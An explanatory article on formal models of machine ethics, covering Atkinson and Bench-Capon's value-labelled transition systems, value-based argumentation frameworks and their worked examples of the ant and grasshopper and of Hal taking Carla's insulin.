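# Machine ethics with value-labelled transition systems: what formal models of moral reasoning can and cannot capture

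## Moral choices drawn as states and transitions

Machine ethics is a field between computer science and moral philosophy that studies how designers can get machines that act with some independence, such as driverless cars, to behave acceptably towards people. *Artificial Morality and Machine Ethics* distinguishes a narrow and a wider sense of the term. In the narrow sense, researchers ask which moral standards an artificial agent should have. The agent might follow utilitarian principles, which judge an act by its consequences, or deontological ones, which judge it by whether it keeps to a rule, or it might reason case by case without principles. In the wider sense, researchers ask whether society should delegate moral decisions to machines, and what moral and legal status such machines would have.

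One approach to the narrow question is to draw a moral problem as a diagram. Katie Atkinson and Trevor Bench-Capon, computer scientists at the University of Liverpool, developed the best-known version from 2006 on. The nodes are states of the world, and the arrows show how actions lead from one state to another. Each arrow is labelled with the values that the change promotes or demotes. A value is a lasting concern, such as life or justice, that gives a reason for or against a change. The agent uses a ranking of these values to choose what to do.

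### Built-in safety and moral judgement

A machine can behave well without reasoning about ethics. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor calls such machines implicit ethical agents. Their designs include ethical considerations, typically as safety or security measures. For example, a cash machine has to pay out the right amount, checks that the customer has the funds and often limits daily withdrawals. Aircraft carry devices that warn the pilot when the ground or another plane is too close. An explicit ethical agent, by contrast, can identify ethical information in a variety of situations and determine what it should do. When principles conflict, it can work out a reasonable resolution.

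The classification has two further kinds, one at either end. An ethical impact agent is any agent whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. A digital watch is one if it gets its owner to appointments on time. A full ethical agent makes moral judgements and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do. Moor recommends that researchers aim for explicit agents, since full agents may never exist and implicit ones are too modest a goal. He considers it an empirical question how far a given machine has got. To answer it, he puts more trust in asking the machine to justify its decisions than in comparing them with people's, because people often disagree about ethics.

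Bench-Capon (2019), in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, cuts across this classification by defining a weakly ethical agent as one that behaves in a way people would consider ethical in a human being. The definition adapts Marvin Minsky's account of AI as activity that would count as intelligent if a human had produced it, and it leaves out motives and mental states. The designers supply the moral theory, so an agent that follows rules need not have discovered them, and it does not meet Kant's requirement of following them for the sake of the moral law. Bench-Capon accepts that such an agent may embody a rather thin version of the theory behind it. He adopts this standard because society needs ethical agents now, and weakly ethical ones are feasible, while strongly ethical ones may be a long way off.

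A cash machine could meet this definition. So could an agent that ranks values and chooses accordingly, which is much closer to Moor's explicit agent. The Liverpool papers differ somewhat on how much reasoning they expect of an agent. Bench-Capon writes that his agents need not perform ethical reasoning for themselves, but Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning* (2008), had aimed to make serious moral reasoning computational so that software agents could do it. The two positions are compatible if the designer ranks the values and the agent applies that ranking to a situation.

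### Situations before rules

The 2008 paper starts from the work of R. M. Hare (1919–2002), an Oxford moral philosopher. His theory was an important part of the curriculum in Britain for much of his career, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare described two people who handle their principles badly. One thinks he knows what he ought to do as soon as he has taken in the most general features of a situation. The other will not decide, even in a familiar situation, until he has gone through every detail. Wiser people, in Hare's view, think deeply about the crucial moral questions. Once they have an answer to one, they "crystallize it into a not too specific or detailed form" that they can reuse in similar situations with less thought.

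Hare's *The Language of Morals* (1952) helps explain how a single decision can give rise to a principle. Hare imagines a man without settled principles who has just made a choice and has to say why. The man may reply that he simply felt like it and might decide differently another time. Or he may reply that he was seeking certain effects and avoiding others. If he gives the second answer, he has already started to form principles, because he chose the effects for what they are.

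Atkinson and Bench-Capon conclude from this that serious moral reasoning produces moral norms (rules that oblige, permit or forbid an action in a kind of situation) rather than starting from them. People can still apply norms in everyday decisions. But a formal model of serious moral reasoning has to start with what the people in the situation can do, what would follow, and what matters about the differences between those outcomes.

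Hare may have moved away from this position. Bench-Capon notes that in *Moral Thinking* (1981) Hare thought people should feel bad about violating a principle even when they recognise an exception, which suggests that principles do more than save effort. Hare also worried that people under stress "cook" their moral reasoning to suit themselves, so they might do better to stick to the rule. Bench-Capon keeps Hare's 1963 view, arguing that artificial agents should not be vulnerable to stress. This answers only part of the worry, since an agent unaffected by stress can still reason from a description of the situation that somebody else has slanted.

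### The parts of a transition system

Atkinson and Bench-Capon represent situations with an action-based alternating transition system (AATS), which they credit to Wooldridge and van der Hoek's *On obligations and normative ability* (2005). That paper used the AATS to study norms. It extended alternating-time temporal logic, a logic for reasoning about what agents and groups of agents have the power to bring about, to connect ability with obligation. Atkinson and Bench-Capon explain that the AATS in that work models the physical properties of a system, meaning the actions that agents can perform when no norms are in force, whether or not those actions are legal or useful. A norm then constrains those actions. This suits Hare's order of work well, because one can draw the whole structure before anyone lays down a rule.

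Another advantage, according to Atkinson and Bench-Capon's *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments about Action* (2007), is that the structure is public, so two parties can argue over it without appealing to either one's private beliefs and desires. An agent's beliefs still determine which AATS it constructs.

The standard illustration combines two stories with a moral. In Aesop's fable, the ant works through the summer while the grasshopper plays. When winter comes, the grasshopper asks the ant for food, the ant refuses, and the grasshopper dies. In a version of the biblical parable of the prodigal son, the father works and the son plays, but the father forgives and feeds him. Bench-Capon treats these as one situation with different choices. A worker produces more food than he needs, so he can either feed a player or feast on the surplus. Food does not last through the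 following summer, so every year begins with empty stores.

The first element of an AATS is a finite set of states, Q, one of which is the initial state. In the scenario, a state consists of a few facts about each agent and the season. An agent is alive (1) or dead (0) and has no food (0), enough (1) or a surplus (2), and the season is summer (1) or winter (0). Each state is written as five digits, which stand for the ant's life, the grasshopper's life, the ant's food, the grasshopper's food and the season, in that order. The initial state, q1, is 11001, meaning that both agents are alive, neither has food and it is summer. The five digits allow 72 combinations, but few of them can be reached from q1.

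The next components are the set of agents, Ag, and a set of actions, Acᵢ, for each agent i. The action sets do not overlap, so the ant's working and the grasshopper's working are different actions, and a list of actions always shows who did what. A precondition function, ρ, assigns to each action the states in which the agent can perform it. Working and playing are available in summer. Giving food away requires a surplus and somebody who lacks food, so the ant can do it only in a winter after he has worked and the grasshopper has played.

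Bench-Capon begins with a diagram of one agent's options, in which an agent that has played all summer can only ask for food in winter. Asking leads to either food or death, and the diagram cannot show which, because the outcome depends on the other agent. The steps of an AATS are therefore joint actions, each consisting of one action from every agent. The set of all joint actions, J, is the product of the agents' individual action sets. In q1, the ant and the grasshopper have two summer actions each, so there are four joint actions.

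The transition function, τ, takes a state and a joint action and returns the resulting state. It is a partial function, undefined for some pairs, because not every joint action is possible in every state. Each possible joint action leads to exactly one state, so an agent that knows the diagram and the current state can be unsure of the outcome only because it does not know what the other agents will do.

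From q1, if both agents work, they reach q3, a winter in which both have a surplus (11220). If both play, they reach q2, a winter in which both are alive but neither has food (11000), and both starve. If the ant works and the grasshopper plays, they reach q6 (11200), where the ant has a surplus and the grasshopper has nothing. The fourth joint action reverses these roles. In q6 only the ant decides what happens next. If he gives her food, they reach q5, where both are alive at the end of the winter. If he refuses, they reach q7, where she is dead and he carries on alone. The path from q3 also goes through q5 and back to q1, where the agents again choose between work and play.

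The last two elements connect the states with language. Φ is a set of atomic propositions, which are statements that are either true or false, and the interpretation function π gives the propositions that are true in each state. In q6, the ant and the grasshopper are alive, the ant has a surplus, and it is not summer. (Strictly, the digit for food has three settings and so needs more than one proposition.) The choice of propositions limits what the model can distinguish. The scenario has no proposition for illness, so a grasshopper who was too sick to work ends up in the same state as one who refused to. An exception for the sick would need a richer description of the state, and the designer would have to think of the extra facts beforehand, as Bench-Capon points out about exceptions in general.

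In full, an AATS is the tuple ⟨Q, q₀, Ag, Ac₁, …, Acₙ, ρ, τ, Φ, π⟩, where q₀ is the initial state, here q1. Bench-Capon also draws the scenario for the community as a whole, without naming individuals. In that version, everyone works, everyone plays, or some work and others play. He considers this version the useful one for deciding what the community's law should be.

### Values on the arrows

Nothing in the structure so far makes one state better than another, so Atkinson and Bench-Capon add a finite set of values, V, and a valuation function, δ. They stress that the values are descriptions, such as life, liberty and happiness, rather than numeric quantities. δ(q, q′, v) returns + if the step from state q to state q′ promotes value v, – if it demotes v, and = if it is neutral. The result is an AATS with values, or AATS+V.

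The papers attach values to agents in slightly different ways. The 2007 and 2008 papers give each agent its own set of values, which may overlap with other agents' sets. Bench-Capon uses a single set, with a subscript to show which agent a value concerns. The scenario needs only life (L) and pleasure (P) for the ant (a) and the grasshopper (g). Working demotes an agent's own pleasure, while playing and feasting promote it. In the table, a winter's feasting is part of a single step.

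| Step | Joint action | Pₐ | P_g | Lₐ | L_g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q1 to q3 | both work | – | – | = | = |
| q1 to q2 | both play | + | + | = | = |
| q1 to q6 | ant works, grasshopper plays | – | + | = | = |
| q2 onwards | neither has food; both die | = | = | – | – |
| q3 to q5 | both eat and feast | + | + | = | = |
| q6 to q5 | grasshopper asks, ant gives | = | = | = | + |
| q6 to q7 | grasshopper asks, ant refuses and feasts | + | = | = | – |

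Each mark applies to one step only. When both agents play in summer, both lives are marked neutral, even though starvation comes next, because the demotion of life is marked on the following arrow. An agent that looks only one step ahead will miss that demotion.

If the ant gives the grasshopper food in winter, he loses his feast, but his pleasure gets = rather than – because the mark compares the state he reaches with the state he leaves, not with what he could have had by refusing. Bench-Capon has the gift promote the grasshopper's life, although the same comparison might seem to make it neutral, since she is alive both before and after it. The gift changes whether she has food, and the definition of δ, which fixes only the form of the marks, leaves whoever draws the diagram to judge that food in winter counts as life.

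The fable and the parable follow the same arrows as far as q6, where the ant moves to q7 and the father to q5. At q6, one arrow is labelled with the agent's own pleasure (P) and the other with the other character's life (L). Ranking P above L leads to q7, and the reverse ranking leads to q5. An argument scheme, a standard pattern for stating a provisional reason to act, turns these labels into reasons that an agent can weigh.

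## How value labels lead to a decision

An agent with a labelled diagram still needs a procedure for choosing an action. In their 2007 paper, Atkinson and Bench-Capon divide this procedure into three stages. The first is problem formulation, in which the agent decides which facts, actions and values are relevant and draws the diagram accordingly. The second is epistemic reasoning, in which it works out which state it is in. The third is action selection, in which it builds arguments for and against the available actions and weighs them by its value order. They compare this to a court case, in which the court first decides what evidence to admit, then resolves conflicts in that evidence, and finally rules on the points of law.

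Separating the stages helps locate disagreements. Two agents that agree on the diagram and the current state will generate the same arguments, so if they still disagree about what to do, they must rank the values differently.

### From a label to an argument

The argument scheme comes from the work of Douglas Walton, a philosopher who catalogued common patterns of argument. In one of his patterns, an agent has a goal, an action is sufficient to achieve it, and so the agent ought to perform the action. Atkinson and Bench-Capon split Walton's goal into three parts: the state that results, the feature of that state that the agent wants, and the value that makes the feature worth wanting. The positive form of their scheme is roughly as follows:

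- In circumstances R, do action A, because it leads to new circumstances S, in which goal G holds, and G promotes value V.

The negative form recommends an action as a way of avoiding something:

- In circumstances R, do action A, to avoid circumstances S, in which G would hold and would demote value V.

At q6, the ant has an argument of each kind for giving the grasshopper food. He should do so because it leads to q5, where she has eaten, which promotes her life. He should also do so to avoid q7, where she is dead, which demotes her life. But the arrow to q7 has a plus sign for his own pleasure, so there is also a positive argument for refusing.

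In terms of the AATS, there is an argument for agent i to play its part in joint action j when four conditions hold:

- the current state is qₓ, and i can perform its part of j there;
- τ(qₓ, j) = q_y, so the joint action leads to q_y;
- some proposition p is true in q_y but not in qₓ (this is the goal);
- δ(qₓ, q_y, v) = +, so the step promotes value v.

*Automating Argumentation for Deliberation in Cases of Conflict of Interest* (Chorley, Bench-Capon and McBurney) describes a program that generates an argument for an action from each plus sign on an arrow in the diagram, and an argument against it from each minus sign. If an arrow is neutral on every value, the program still generates a weak argument for the action, since avoiding harm may be the best the agent can do. An agent in an AATS can refrain from one action only by performing another, so a minus sign alone does not show which action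 to take instead. If every positive argument fails, the program chooses the action that demotes the least important value.

### The seventeen critical questions

An argument made with the scheme is presumptive, meaning it stands until somebody raises a challenge its proponent cannot answer. Walton listed four such challenges. Atkinson's doctoral thesis (2005) expanded them to sixteen, and the move to joint actions added a seventeenth. The 2007 paper assigns them to the three stages.

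| Stage | Critical questions |
|---|---|
| Formulating the problem | 2. Does the action have the stated consequences? 3. Do they bring about the goal? 4. Does the goal promote the value? 12–15. Are the circumstances, the action, the consequences and the goal possible? 16. Is the value a legitimate one? |
| Settling the facts | 1. Are the circumstances as described? 17. Will the other agent do its part? |
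| Choosing the action | 5–7. Is there another way to get the same consequences, goal or value? 8. Is there a side effect that demotes the same value? 9. Is there one that demotes another value? 10. Does the action promote another value? 11. Does it rule out an action that would promote another value? |

The eight questions about formulating the problem arise when two agents have drawn different diagrams. For example, one agent may recognise an action or value that the other has left out. An agent reasoning alone has only its own diagram, and Chorley and her colleagues drop these questions from their program.

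Question 9 matters most in moral cases. It applies when a step that promotes one value has a minus sign for another. At q6, the argument that the ant should refuse so that he can feast is open to question 9, because refusing demotes the grasshopper's life. Question 10 is unusual because it supports the action but challenges the stated reason for it, suggesting that the agent may really be pursuing something else.

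Question 17 applies when two joint actions contain the same action by agent i but lead to different states. In the first summer, for example, the grasshopper may plan to play while the ant works, but she will starve if he plays too. She can answer the question by showing that the ant has his own reason to work, because he would starve as well if he played. Chorley and colleagues explain that, in general, the answer depends on the other agent's value order, because that agent may also have a stronger reason not to cooperate.

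Their program uses three questions. Two are about bad results and the other agent. The third is whether a state that looks good now leads only to worse ones. To answer it, the agent must look several steps ahead, with a cut-off for paths that do not end.

### When an attack succeeds

Critical questions produce conflicting arguments, so the agent needs a way to decide which to accept. Phan Minh Dung's argumentation frameworks (1995) represent such a conflict as a graph in which the nodes are arguments and an arrow from one to another means that the first attacks the second. In Dung's frameworks, an attack succeeds whenever the attacking argument is acceptable. Bench-Capon, in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003), considers this a poor fit for law and ethics, where people can agree about the arguments and still disagree about which concern matters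 more.

He therefore defines a value-based argumentation framework (VAF) as a tuple ⟨AR, attacks, V, val, P⟩. AR is a finite set of arguments, and "attacks" is the relation between them. V is a set of values, and the function val assigns one value to each argument. P is the set of audiences, each a possible ordering of the values. Argument A defeats argument B for a given audience if and only if A attacks B and the audience does not rank val(B) above val(A). An attack therefore succeeds if the attacking argument has the more important value, if both arguments have the same value, or if the audience has no preference between their values.

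A preferred extension is a set of arguments that an audience can accept together. No argument in the set defeats another, the set defeats every argument that defeats one of its members, and adding any more arguments would break one of these conditions.

Bench-Capon's example is the case of Hal and Carla, which the legal philosopher Jules Coleman discussed in *Risks and Wrongs* (1992). Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own and urgently needs more to stay alive. Carla, also diabetic, keeps insulin in her house, but Hal does not have permission to enter. May he break in and take it, and if so, does he owe her compensation?

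In its simplest form, the debate has three arguments. The necessity argument, whose value is life, is that a person may use another's property to save his own life. The property argument, whose value is property, is that infringing Carla's property rights is wrong, and it attacks the necessity argument. The compensation argument, whose value is also property, is that Hal does not infringe Carla's rights if he pays her, and it attacks the property argument. Nothing attacks the compensation argument, and it defeats the property argument because the two have the same value. The necessity argument then has no attacker left. Hal may take the insulin but must pay, whichever value ranks higher. Bench-Capon calls an argument "objectively acceptable" if every audience accepts it.

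The legal scholar George Christie objected that nobody should die because of poverty. Hal would be justified in taking the insulin even if he were too poor to pay, so Christie concluded that Hal cannot have an obligation to pay even when he is able to. This poverty argument is labelled with the value life and attacks the compensation argument. For an audience that ranks life above property, the poverty argument defeats the compensation argument. The property argument then survives, but it cannot defeat the necessity argument because life ranks higher, so Hal may take the insulin and need not pay. An audience that ranks property above life still requires him to pay. In a framework without values, Christie's objection would have the opposite of its intended effect, because the property argument would survive and defeat the necessity argument.

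To compute an extension, one accepts every argument that no other argument defeats, removes the arguments that the accepted ones defeat, and repeats this with the rest. This works if the successful attacks do not form a loop. A strict ranking breaks any loop with at least two values, because somewhere in the loop an argument with a lower-ranked value attacks one with a higher-ranked value and fails. Bench-Capon shows that if no loop consists of arguments with a single value, each strict ranking gives exactly one non-empty preferred extension.

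Facts need separate treatment, because a preference for life over property cannot change how much insulin Carla has. Bench-Capon treats fact as a special value that every audience must rank first. If a fact is uncertain, the claim and its denial attack each other, and even a single value order can give more than one preferred extension.

### Hal and Carla as a transition system

The graphs so far came directly from the debate between Coleman and Christie. In their 2008 paper, Atkinson and Bench-Capon instead derive the arguments from an AATS. The model records whether each person has insulin, has money and is alive. This would give eight combinations, but a person with insulin stays alive in the model, which rules out the two in which someone is dead and has insulin. Each person therefore has six possible states, which gives 36 joint states for the two people.

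Hal and Carla both start alive, but only Carla has insulin. The four possible starting states (the numbering starts over here) differ only in who has money: neither in q0, only Carla in q1, only Hal in q2, and both in q3.

Hal has no time to buy insulin, so his first choice is between taking Carla's and doing nothing. If he does nothing, he dies and nothing else happens. If he takes it, he survives, but Carla will soon need a replacement. If she has money, she can buy more. If Hal has money, he can then compensate her by buying insulin and giving it to her. If neither of them buys any, Carla dies.

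The model gives each person two values, life (L) and freedom (F). Life is demoted when the person dies. Freedom, meaning the ability to act in a given situation, is demoted when the person's money runs out. Hal's values are L_H and F_H, and Carla's are L_C and F_C. Atkinson and Bench-Capon assume that everyone ranks a person's life above that same person's freedom, because a person has to be alive to exercise freedom. An agent may still rank its own freedom above the other person's life.

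The arrows in this diagram have only minus signs: L_H when Hal does nothing, L_C when nobody replaces Carla's insulin, F_C when she buys more, and F_H when he compensates her. These labels yield thirteen arguments. The last column of the table lists the attacks used in the calculations.

| | Argument | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Hal should take the insulin, or he will die | L_H | none |
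| A2 | If Carla has no money, Hal should not take it, or she will die | L_C | A1 |
| A3 | Hal should take it and compensate Carla | L_C, F_C | A2, A5 |
| A4 | Carla has money | fact | A2, A6 |
| A5 | If Hal has money, he should take it and Carla should buy more | L_C, F_H | A2, A3 |
| A6 | Carla has no money | fact | A4, A5, A13 |
| A7 | Carla should not buy more, or she will have no money | F_C | A5 |
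| A8 | Hal cannot compensate her if he has no money | fact | A3 |
| A9 | Hal has money | fact | A8, A10, A13 |
| A10 | Hal has no money | fact | A9 |
| A11 | If only Carla has money, Hal should not take it, or she will have to spend hers | F_C | A1 |
| A12 | Hal should take it and not compensate her, or he will have no money | F_H | A3 |
| A13 | If Hal has no money, he should take it and Carla should buy more | L_C | A2 |

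Several of these arguments correspond to critical questions. A2 and A11 concern side effects on another value, and A4 and A6 are about whether the circumstances are as assumed. A5 depends on Carla doing her part, so question 17 applies to it. A7 is a reason for her not to do it, but this attack fails because everyone ranks her life above her freedom.

Some attacks in the paper's list do not match its calculations. In the list, A12 attacks A5, but both arguments recommend that Hal keep his money, and the calculations use A12 against A3. The list also includes an attack by A9 on A11, which makes sense because A11 assumes that Hal has no money, but nothing attacks A11 in the calculations. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's original 2006 version has the same wording. Neither mismatch changes the result when both people count equally.

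A3 and A5 raise two further problems. They extend two steps ahead, but as Atkinson and Bench-Capon point out in *Taking the Long View*, the original scheme covers only the next state. They also have two values each, but val assigns only one value to an argument. *Preference based argumentation* generalises the framework to allow several. In the insulin case, A3 and A5 share L_C, so Atkinson and Bench-Capon settle the conflict by comparing F_C with F_H.

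### Working out the starting states

In q0, neither Hal nor Carla has money, so A6 and A10 are true. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. A10 defeats A9, which leaves A8 without an attacker. A8 defeats A3, so Hal cannot compensate Carla.
2. A6 defeats A4, A5 and A13, so Carla cannot buy more insulin.
3. Every argument that attacked A2 has now gone, and A2 stands.
4. A2 and A11 both attack A1. A1 survives only if Hal's life ranks above both Carla's life and her freedom.

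If it does, the preferred extension contains both A1 and A2, and Hal should take the insulin. Nothing has refuted A2, but its attack fails. Atkinson and Bench-Capon call such an argument ineffective, and they use only effective arguments to choose actions.

If the two lives rank equally, A2 defeats A1, because an attack succeeds when neither value ranks higher. Hal should then leave the insulin where it is, and he dies. This result depends on the authors' graph, in which A2 attacks A1 but A1 does not attack A2, even though each gives a reason to prevent a death and the two recommend incompatible actions. If the attack went both ways, equal lives would give two preferred extensions, one with each argument, leaving the choice open. When the authors consider a law for the case, they say a legislator would be indifferent between the two outcomes.

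In q2, only Hal has money, so A6 and A9 are true. This makes compensation possible:

1. A9 defeats A10, A8 and A13. Nothing now prevents Hal from compensating Carla.
2. A6 defeats A4 and A5, because Carla cannot buy insulin herself.
3. The only remaining attack on A3 comes from A12, Hal's wish to keep his money. It fails if Carla's life ranks above his freedom.
4. A3 then stands and defeats A2, since both have the value L_C.
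5. A11 is the last attacker of A1, and it fails if Hal's life ranks above Carla's freedom.

An agent that ranks both lives above both freedoms accepts A1 and A3, so Hal should take the insulin and compensate Carla. If Hal ranks his own freedom above Carla's life, A12 defeats A3 and no argument counters A2. He still takes the insulin because he ranks his own life above hers, but he does not compensate her.

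In q1, Carla has money and Hal does not. A4 defeats A2 because Carla can replace the insulin herself, and A8 rules out compensation. The only remaining attack on A1 is from A11. In q3, where both have money, A4 again defeats A2, but A3 and A5 are both available and attack each other. Carla gets her insulin either way, and the choice between A3 and A5 determines whose money pays for it.

The first three columns of this table give the published results. The last column shows what follows when the two lives rank equally, the two freedoms rank equally, and life ranks above freedom.

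| Who has money | A1 (take) survives if | A3 (compensate) survives if | Both people count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| q0: neither | L_H > L_C > F_C | never | Hal should not take it |
| q1: only Carla | L_H > F_C | never | Hal should take it |
| q2: only Hal | L_H > F_C | L_C > F_H | Hal should take it and must compensate |
| q3: both | L_H > F_C | F_C > F_H | Hal should take it and may compensate or not |

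When both people count equally, Hal should take the insulin in every starting state except the one where neither has money. He must compensate Carla only when he has money and she has none. In q3 the two freedoms rank equally, so A3 and A5 defeat each other and there are two preferred extensions. Both contain A1, but only one contains A3. These results partly agree with Christie's view, since Hal does not always have to pay even when he can, but they agree with Coleman's when Carla's life depends on the payment.

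If A9 attacked A11, as in the paper's list, A1 would survive in q2 and q3 under every ranking of values the authors allow. This would change the result only for an audience that ranks Carla's freedom above Hal's life.

These verdicts assume that the judge knows who has money. Hal knows his own finances but not Carla's, so he cannot tell q0 from q1, or q2 from q3. Atkinson and Bench-Capon therefore count an action as justified only if it appears in every preferred extension for every state the agent may be in. Hal can justify taking the insulin if he has money, because A1 appears in all the extensions for q2 and q3, but not if he has none, because A1 survives in q1 but not in q0. For the case where he has no money, they compare five value orders, which differ in how much weight an agent gives to itself, and grade his choice as excusable or praiseworthy.

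### What the graph adds to the labels

Some problems don't need a graph of arguments. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's survey chapter, *Value-based Argumentation*, applies value labels to an old puzzle. A farmer has to get a dog, a chicken and a bag of seeds across a river in a boat that holds only one of them besides himself. If he leaves them together, the dog will eat the chicken and the chicken will eat the seeds. He values his possessions most, then progress, then the dog's company. At each bank he compares the labels on the available moves and picks the best one. He gets everything across without planning ahead.

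The same method fails for Hal if he compares only the next step. Doing nothing has a minus sign for his life, while taking the insulin is neutral on every value because the minus sign for Carla's life is on the following arrow. He would take it in every starting state, including q0. Comparing whole paths works much better. In q2, for example, Hal dies if he does nothing, Carla dies if he takes the insulin without paying, and Hal loses only money if he takes it and pays. An agent that puts life above freedom and treats both people equally will take the insulin and pay. This comparison also gives the graph's verdicts in q1 and q3. In q0 it gives a tie between two deaths, whereas in the graph Hal leaves the insulin because of the one-way attack.

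In this case, the graph does not lead to better decisions once the facts and the value order are settled. It is more useful for explaining a decision and arguing about it. For example, it shows whether somebody has answered an objection or overridden it. In q2, Hal's payment answers A2, the objection that Carla will die, so A2 drops out of the extension. In q0, a Hal who puts his own life first has no answer to A2, so it remains in the extension even though he acts against it. Comparing labels leads to the same action but does not record that he has left a serious objection unanswered.

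The graph also separates disputes about facts from disputes about values. Carla could settle the conflict between A4 and A6 by showing how much money she has. No further information would settle the conflict between A3 and A5 in q3, because it depends on whether her freedom or Hal's matters more. Since one graph covers all the starting states and value orders, people who rank the values differently can look for arguments they all accept.

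Atkinson and Bench-Capon apply the same method to whether a government should install speed cameras to reduce road deaths. They assume that cameras would make drivers slow down and that this would save lives. Cameras intrude on privacy, while the alternative, educating drivers, costs money. A government that ranks its budget first, then life, then privacy will install cameras, and the objection about privacy remains in the extension but has no effect. If money is available and life ranks above the budget, either policy is acceptable. Atkinson and Bench-Capon lean towards education in that case, because the government no longer has to override the objection about privacy. But choosing education means overriding the objection about cost, unless having the money removes that objection. If the budget ranks first and privacy ranks above life, the government can do nothing, because it has no affordable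 way to save lives without intruding on privacy.

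## What makes an order of values a moral one

Value-based argumentation gives an answer for any ranking of the values. Hal can run the same calculation whether he cares only about himself or treats Carla as his equal, and either way he will end up with a consistent set of arguments. The moral content of the answer therefore has to come from the ranking. Atkinson and Bench-Capon use this point to separate two senses of "should". Hal prudently should do what follows from a ranking that puts his own interests first, and morally should do what follows from a ranking that does not depend on whose interests they are.

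### Five orders for the insulin case

Atkinson and Bench-Capon compare five ways of ordering life (L) and freedom (F) for Hal and Carla.

| Order | Hal's ranking | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Morally correct | (L_H = L_C) > (F_H = F_C) | Life comes before freedom, no matter whose |
| Self-interested | L_H > L_C > F_H > F_C | Life comes before freedom, but Hal comes first within each |
| Selfish | L_H > F_H > L_C > F_C | Everything of Hal's comes before anything of Carla's |
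| Noble | L_C > L_H > F_C > F_H | Life comes before freedom, but Carla comes first within each |
| Sacrificial | L_C > F_C > L_H > F_H | Everything of Carla's comes before anything of Hal's |

The name of a ranking depends on who holds it. A self-interested Hal ranks the values as a noble Carla would, and a selfish Hal ranks them as a sacrificial Carla would. Only the morally correct order is the same for both.

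Applying each order to the four starting states gives the following verdicts.

| Order | q0: neither has money | q1: only Carla has | q2: only Hal has | q3: both have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morally correct | leave the insulin | take it | take it and pay | take it, pay or not |
| Self-interested | take it | take it | take it and pay | take it, don't pay |
| Selfish | take it | take it | take it, don't pay | take it, don't pay |
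| Noble | leave it | take it | take it and pay | take it and pay |
| Sacrificial | leave it | leave it | take it only if he pays | take it only if he pays |

A selfish Hal and a self-interested Hal behave differently only in q2, where Carla will die unless he pays. The self-interested Hal favours himself when the stakes are equal, but he does not value his money above her life.

### When Hal does not know what Carla has

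Because Hal does not know whether Carla has money, an order justifies an action only if it recommends that action in both of the states he may be in. Atkinson and Bench-Capon assign moral statuses as follows:

- If the morally correct order justifies an action, the action is obligatory.
- If the morally correct order justifies nothing, an action is permissible if the self-interested, noble or sacrificial order justifies it. It is excusable under the self-interested order, praiseworthy under the noble one and supererogatory (beyond what morality normally requires) under the sacrificial one.
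- If only the selfish order justifies an action, it is prudent but not permissible.

If Hal has money, he is in q2 or q3 and is obliged to take the insulin. The morally correct order does not settle whether he should pay, because payment is required in q2 and optional in q3. The self-interested order doesn't settle this either, since under it he should pay in only one of the two states. Only the selfish order justifies keeping the money, while the noble and sacrificial orders both justify paying. Atkinson and Bench-Capon conclude that he should pay.

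If Hal has no money, he is in q0 or q1, and neither the morally correct order nor the noble order justifies taking the insulin or leaving it. Taking it is excusable because the self-interested order justifies it, and leaving it is supererogatory because the sacrificial order justifies that. If he takes it in q0, Carla dies, and if he leaves it in q1, he dies to save her the price of a replacement. Atkinson and Bench-Capon excuse him for taking it because a rule against doing so would require him to rank her money above his own life.

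This test doesn't depend on how likely each state is. Even if Hal had good evidence that Carla was penniless, q1 would still be possible, and taking her insulin would still count as excusable. But most people would judge him more harshly the surer he was that she would die.

### Doing more than the minimum

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, has a different account of acts beyond duty. McNamara, in *Doing Well Enough* (1996), defines an act as supererogatory if it is permissible and doing the minimum that morality demands would rule it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Framework for Common Sense Morality in Non-Conflict Contexts* illustrates the idea with a person who has to contact somebody on business and can email, phone or visit. More personal contact is better, so emailing is the minimum and visiting is the best option. Phoning goes beyond the minimum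 even though it is not the best option.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon think McNamara's supererogatory acts correspond to the acts they call praiseworthy. They reserve "supererogatory" for the sacrificial order because an agent who gives too much weight to others may fail to meet the original obligation. This cannot happen in McNamara's account, where a supererogatory act is permissible by definition. *Must We Be Perfect?* discusses an argument by the philosopher Claire Benn that going beyond duty does not have to involve great sacrifice.

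The two accounts also disagree about Hal's payment when he has money and doesn't know whether Carla has any. The 2008 scheme classes paying as praiseworthy because the noble order justifies it. But Hal may not keep the money, so he has no lesser acceptable option, and paying is a duty by McNamara's definition. This fits better with Atkinson and Bench-Capon's own conclusion that Hal should pay. Their scheme misclassifies the payment because it grades an act by the order that justifies it, regardless of what else the agent may do.

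McNamara's account requires a set of acceptable options and a ranking of them. The morally correct order can supply the set. In q3, for example, it allows Hal to pay or not. But it ranks the two options equally, which on McNamara's account would make paying morally indifferent. Praising Hal for paying requires a second ranking, such as the noble order, of the options that the first allows.

### Where a moral order could come from

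Bench-Capon and Modgil, in *Rules are Made to be Broken*, summarise the 2008 position as the constraint that an agent should not rank its own lesser values above the more important values of others. This constraint excludes the selfish order, but only once somebody has decided which values are more important. The Liverpool papers suggest several ways to decide.

One justification is impartiality. Atkinson and Bench-Capon argue that people who consider the problem in the abstract do not know whether they will be the one who loses the insulin, so they have no reason to favour Hal over Carla. This gives a reason for the equals signs in the morally correct order, but not for putting life above freedom, because an order that ranked both people's freedom above both people's lives would be just as impartial.

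For that step, Atkinson and Bench-Capon rely on their assumption that each person's life outranks that person's own freedom, which they attribute to a common culture. If the two people also count equally, Carla's life must outrank Hal's freedom. The order therefore depends on the comparison within one person's life. But people do risk their lives for freedom, and life need not be more important than freedom just because it is a precondition of it. Bench-Capon himself gives the similar example of Achilles, who chose glory and an early death over a long life in obscurity without anyone thinking the worse of him.

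Court decisions are a more public source of value orders. Bench-Capon and Modgil note that judges often have to choose between values, so one can infer from their rulings the order that would explain them. The program AGATHA does this by building a theory of a set of cases and then searching for one that explains more of them.

In the debate over Hal and Carla, once Christie's poverty argument is included, a ruling on whether Hal must pay shows whether the court ranks property or life first. If the court rules only that he may take the insulin, it could hold either ranking.

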